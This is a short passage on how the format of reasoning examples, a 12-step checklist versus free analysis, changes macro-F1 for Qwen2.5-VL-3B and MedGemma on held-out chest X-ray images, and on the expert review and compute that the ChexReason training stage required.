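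The form of the examples also matters. Berger and colleagues wrote some as a 12-step checklist and others as a short free analysis. On held-out Boston images, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher macro-F1 with the checklist (0.208) than with free analysis (0.131), while MedGemma did better with free analysis (0.253) than with the checklist (0.139). Such a stage requires writing examples and having experts review them, as well as computing time, which for ChexReason meant at most six passes through 2,000 examples.
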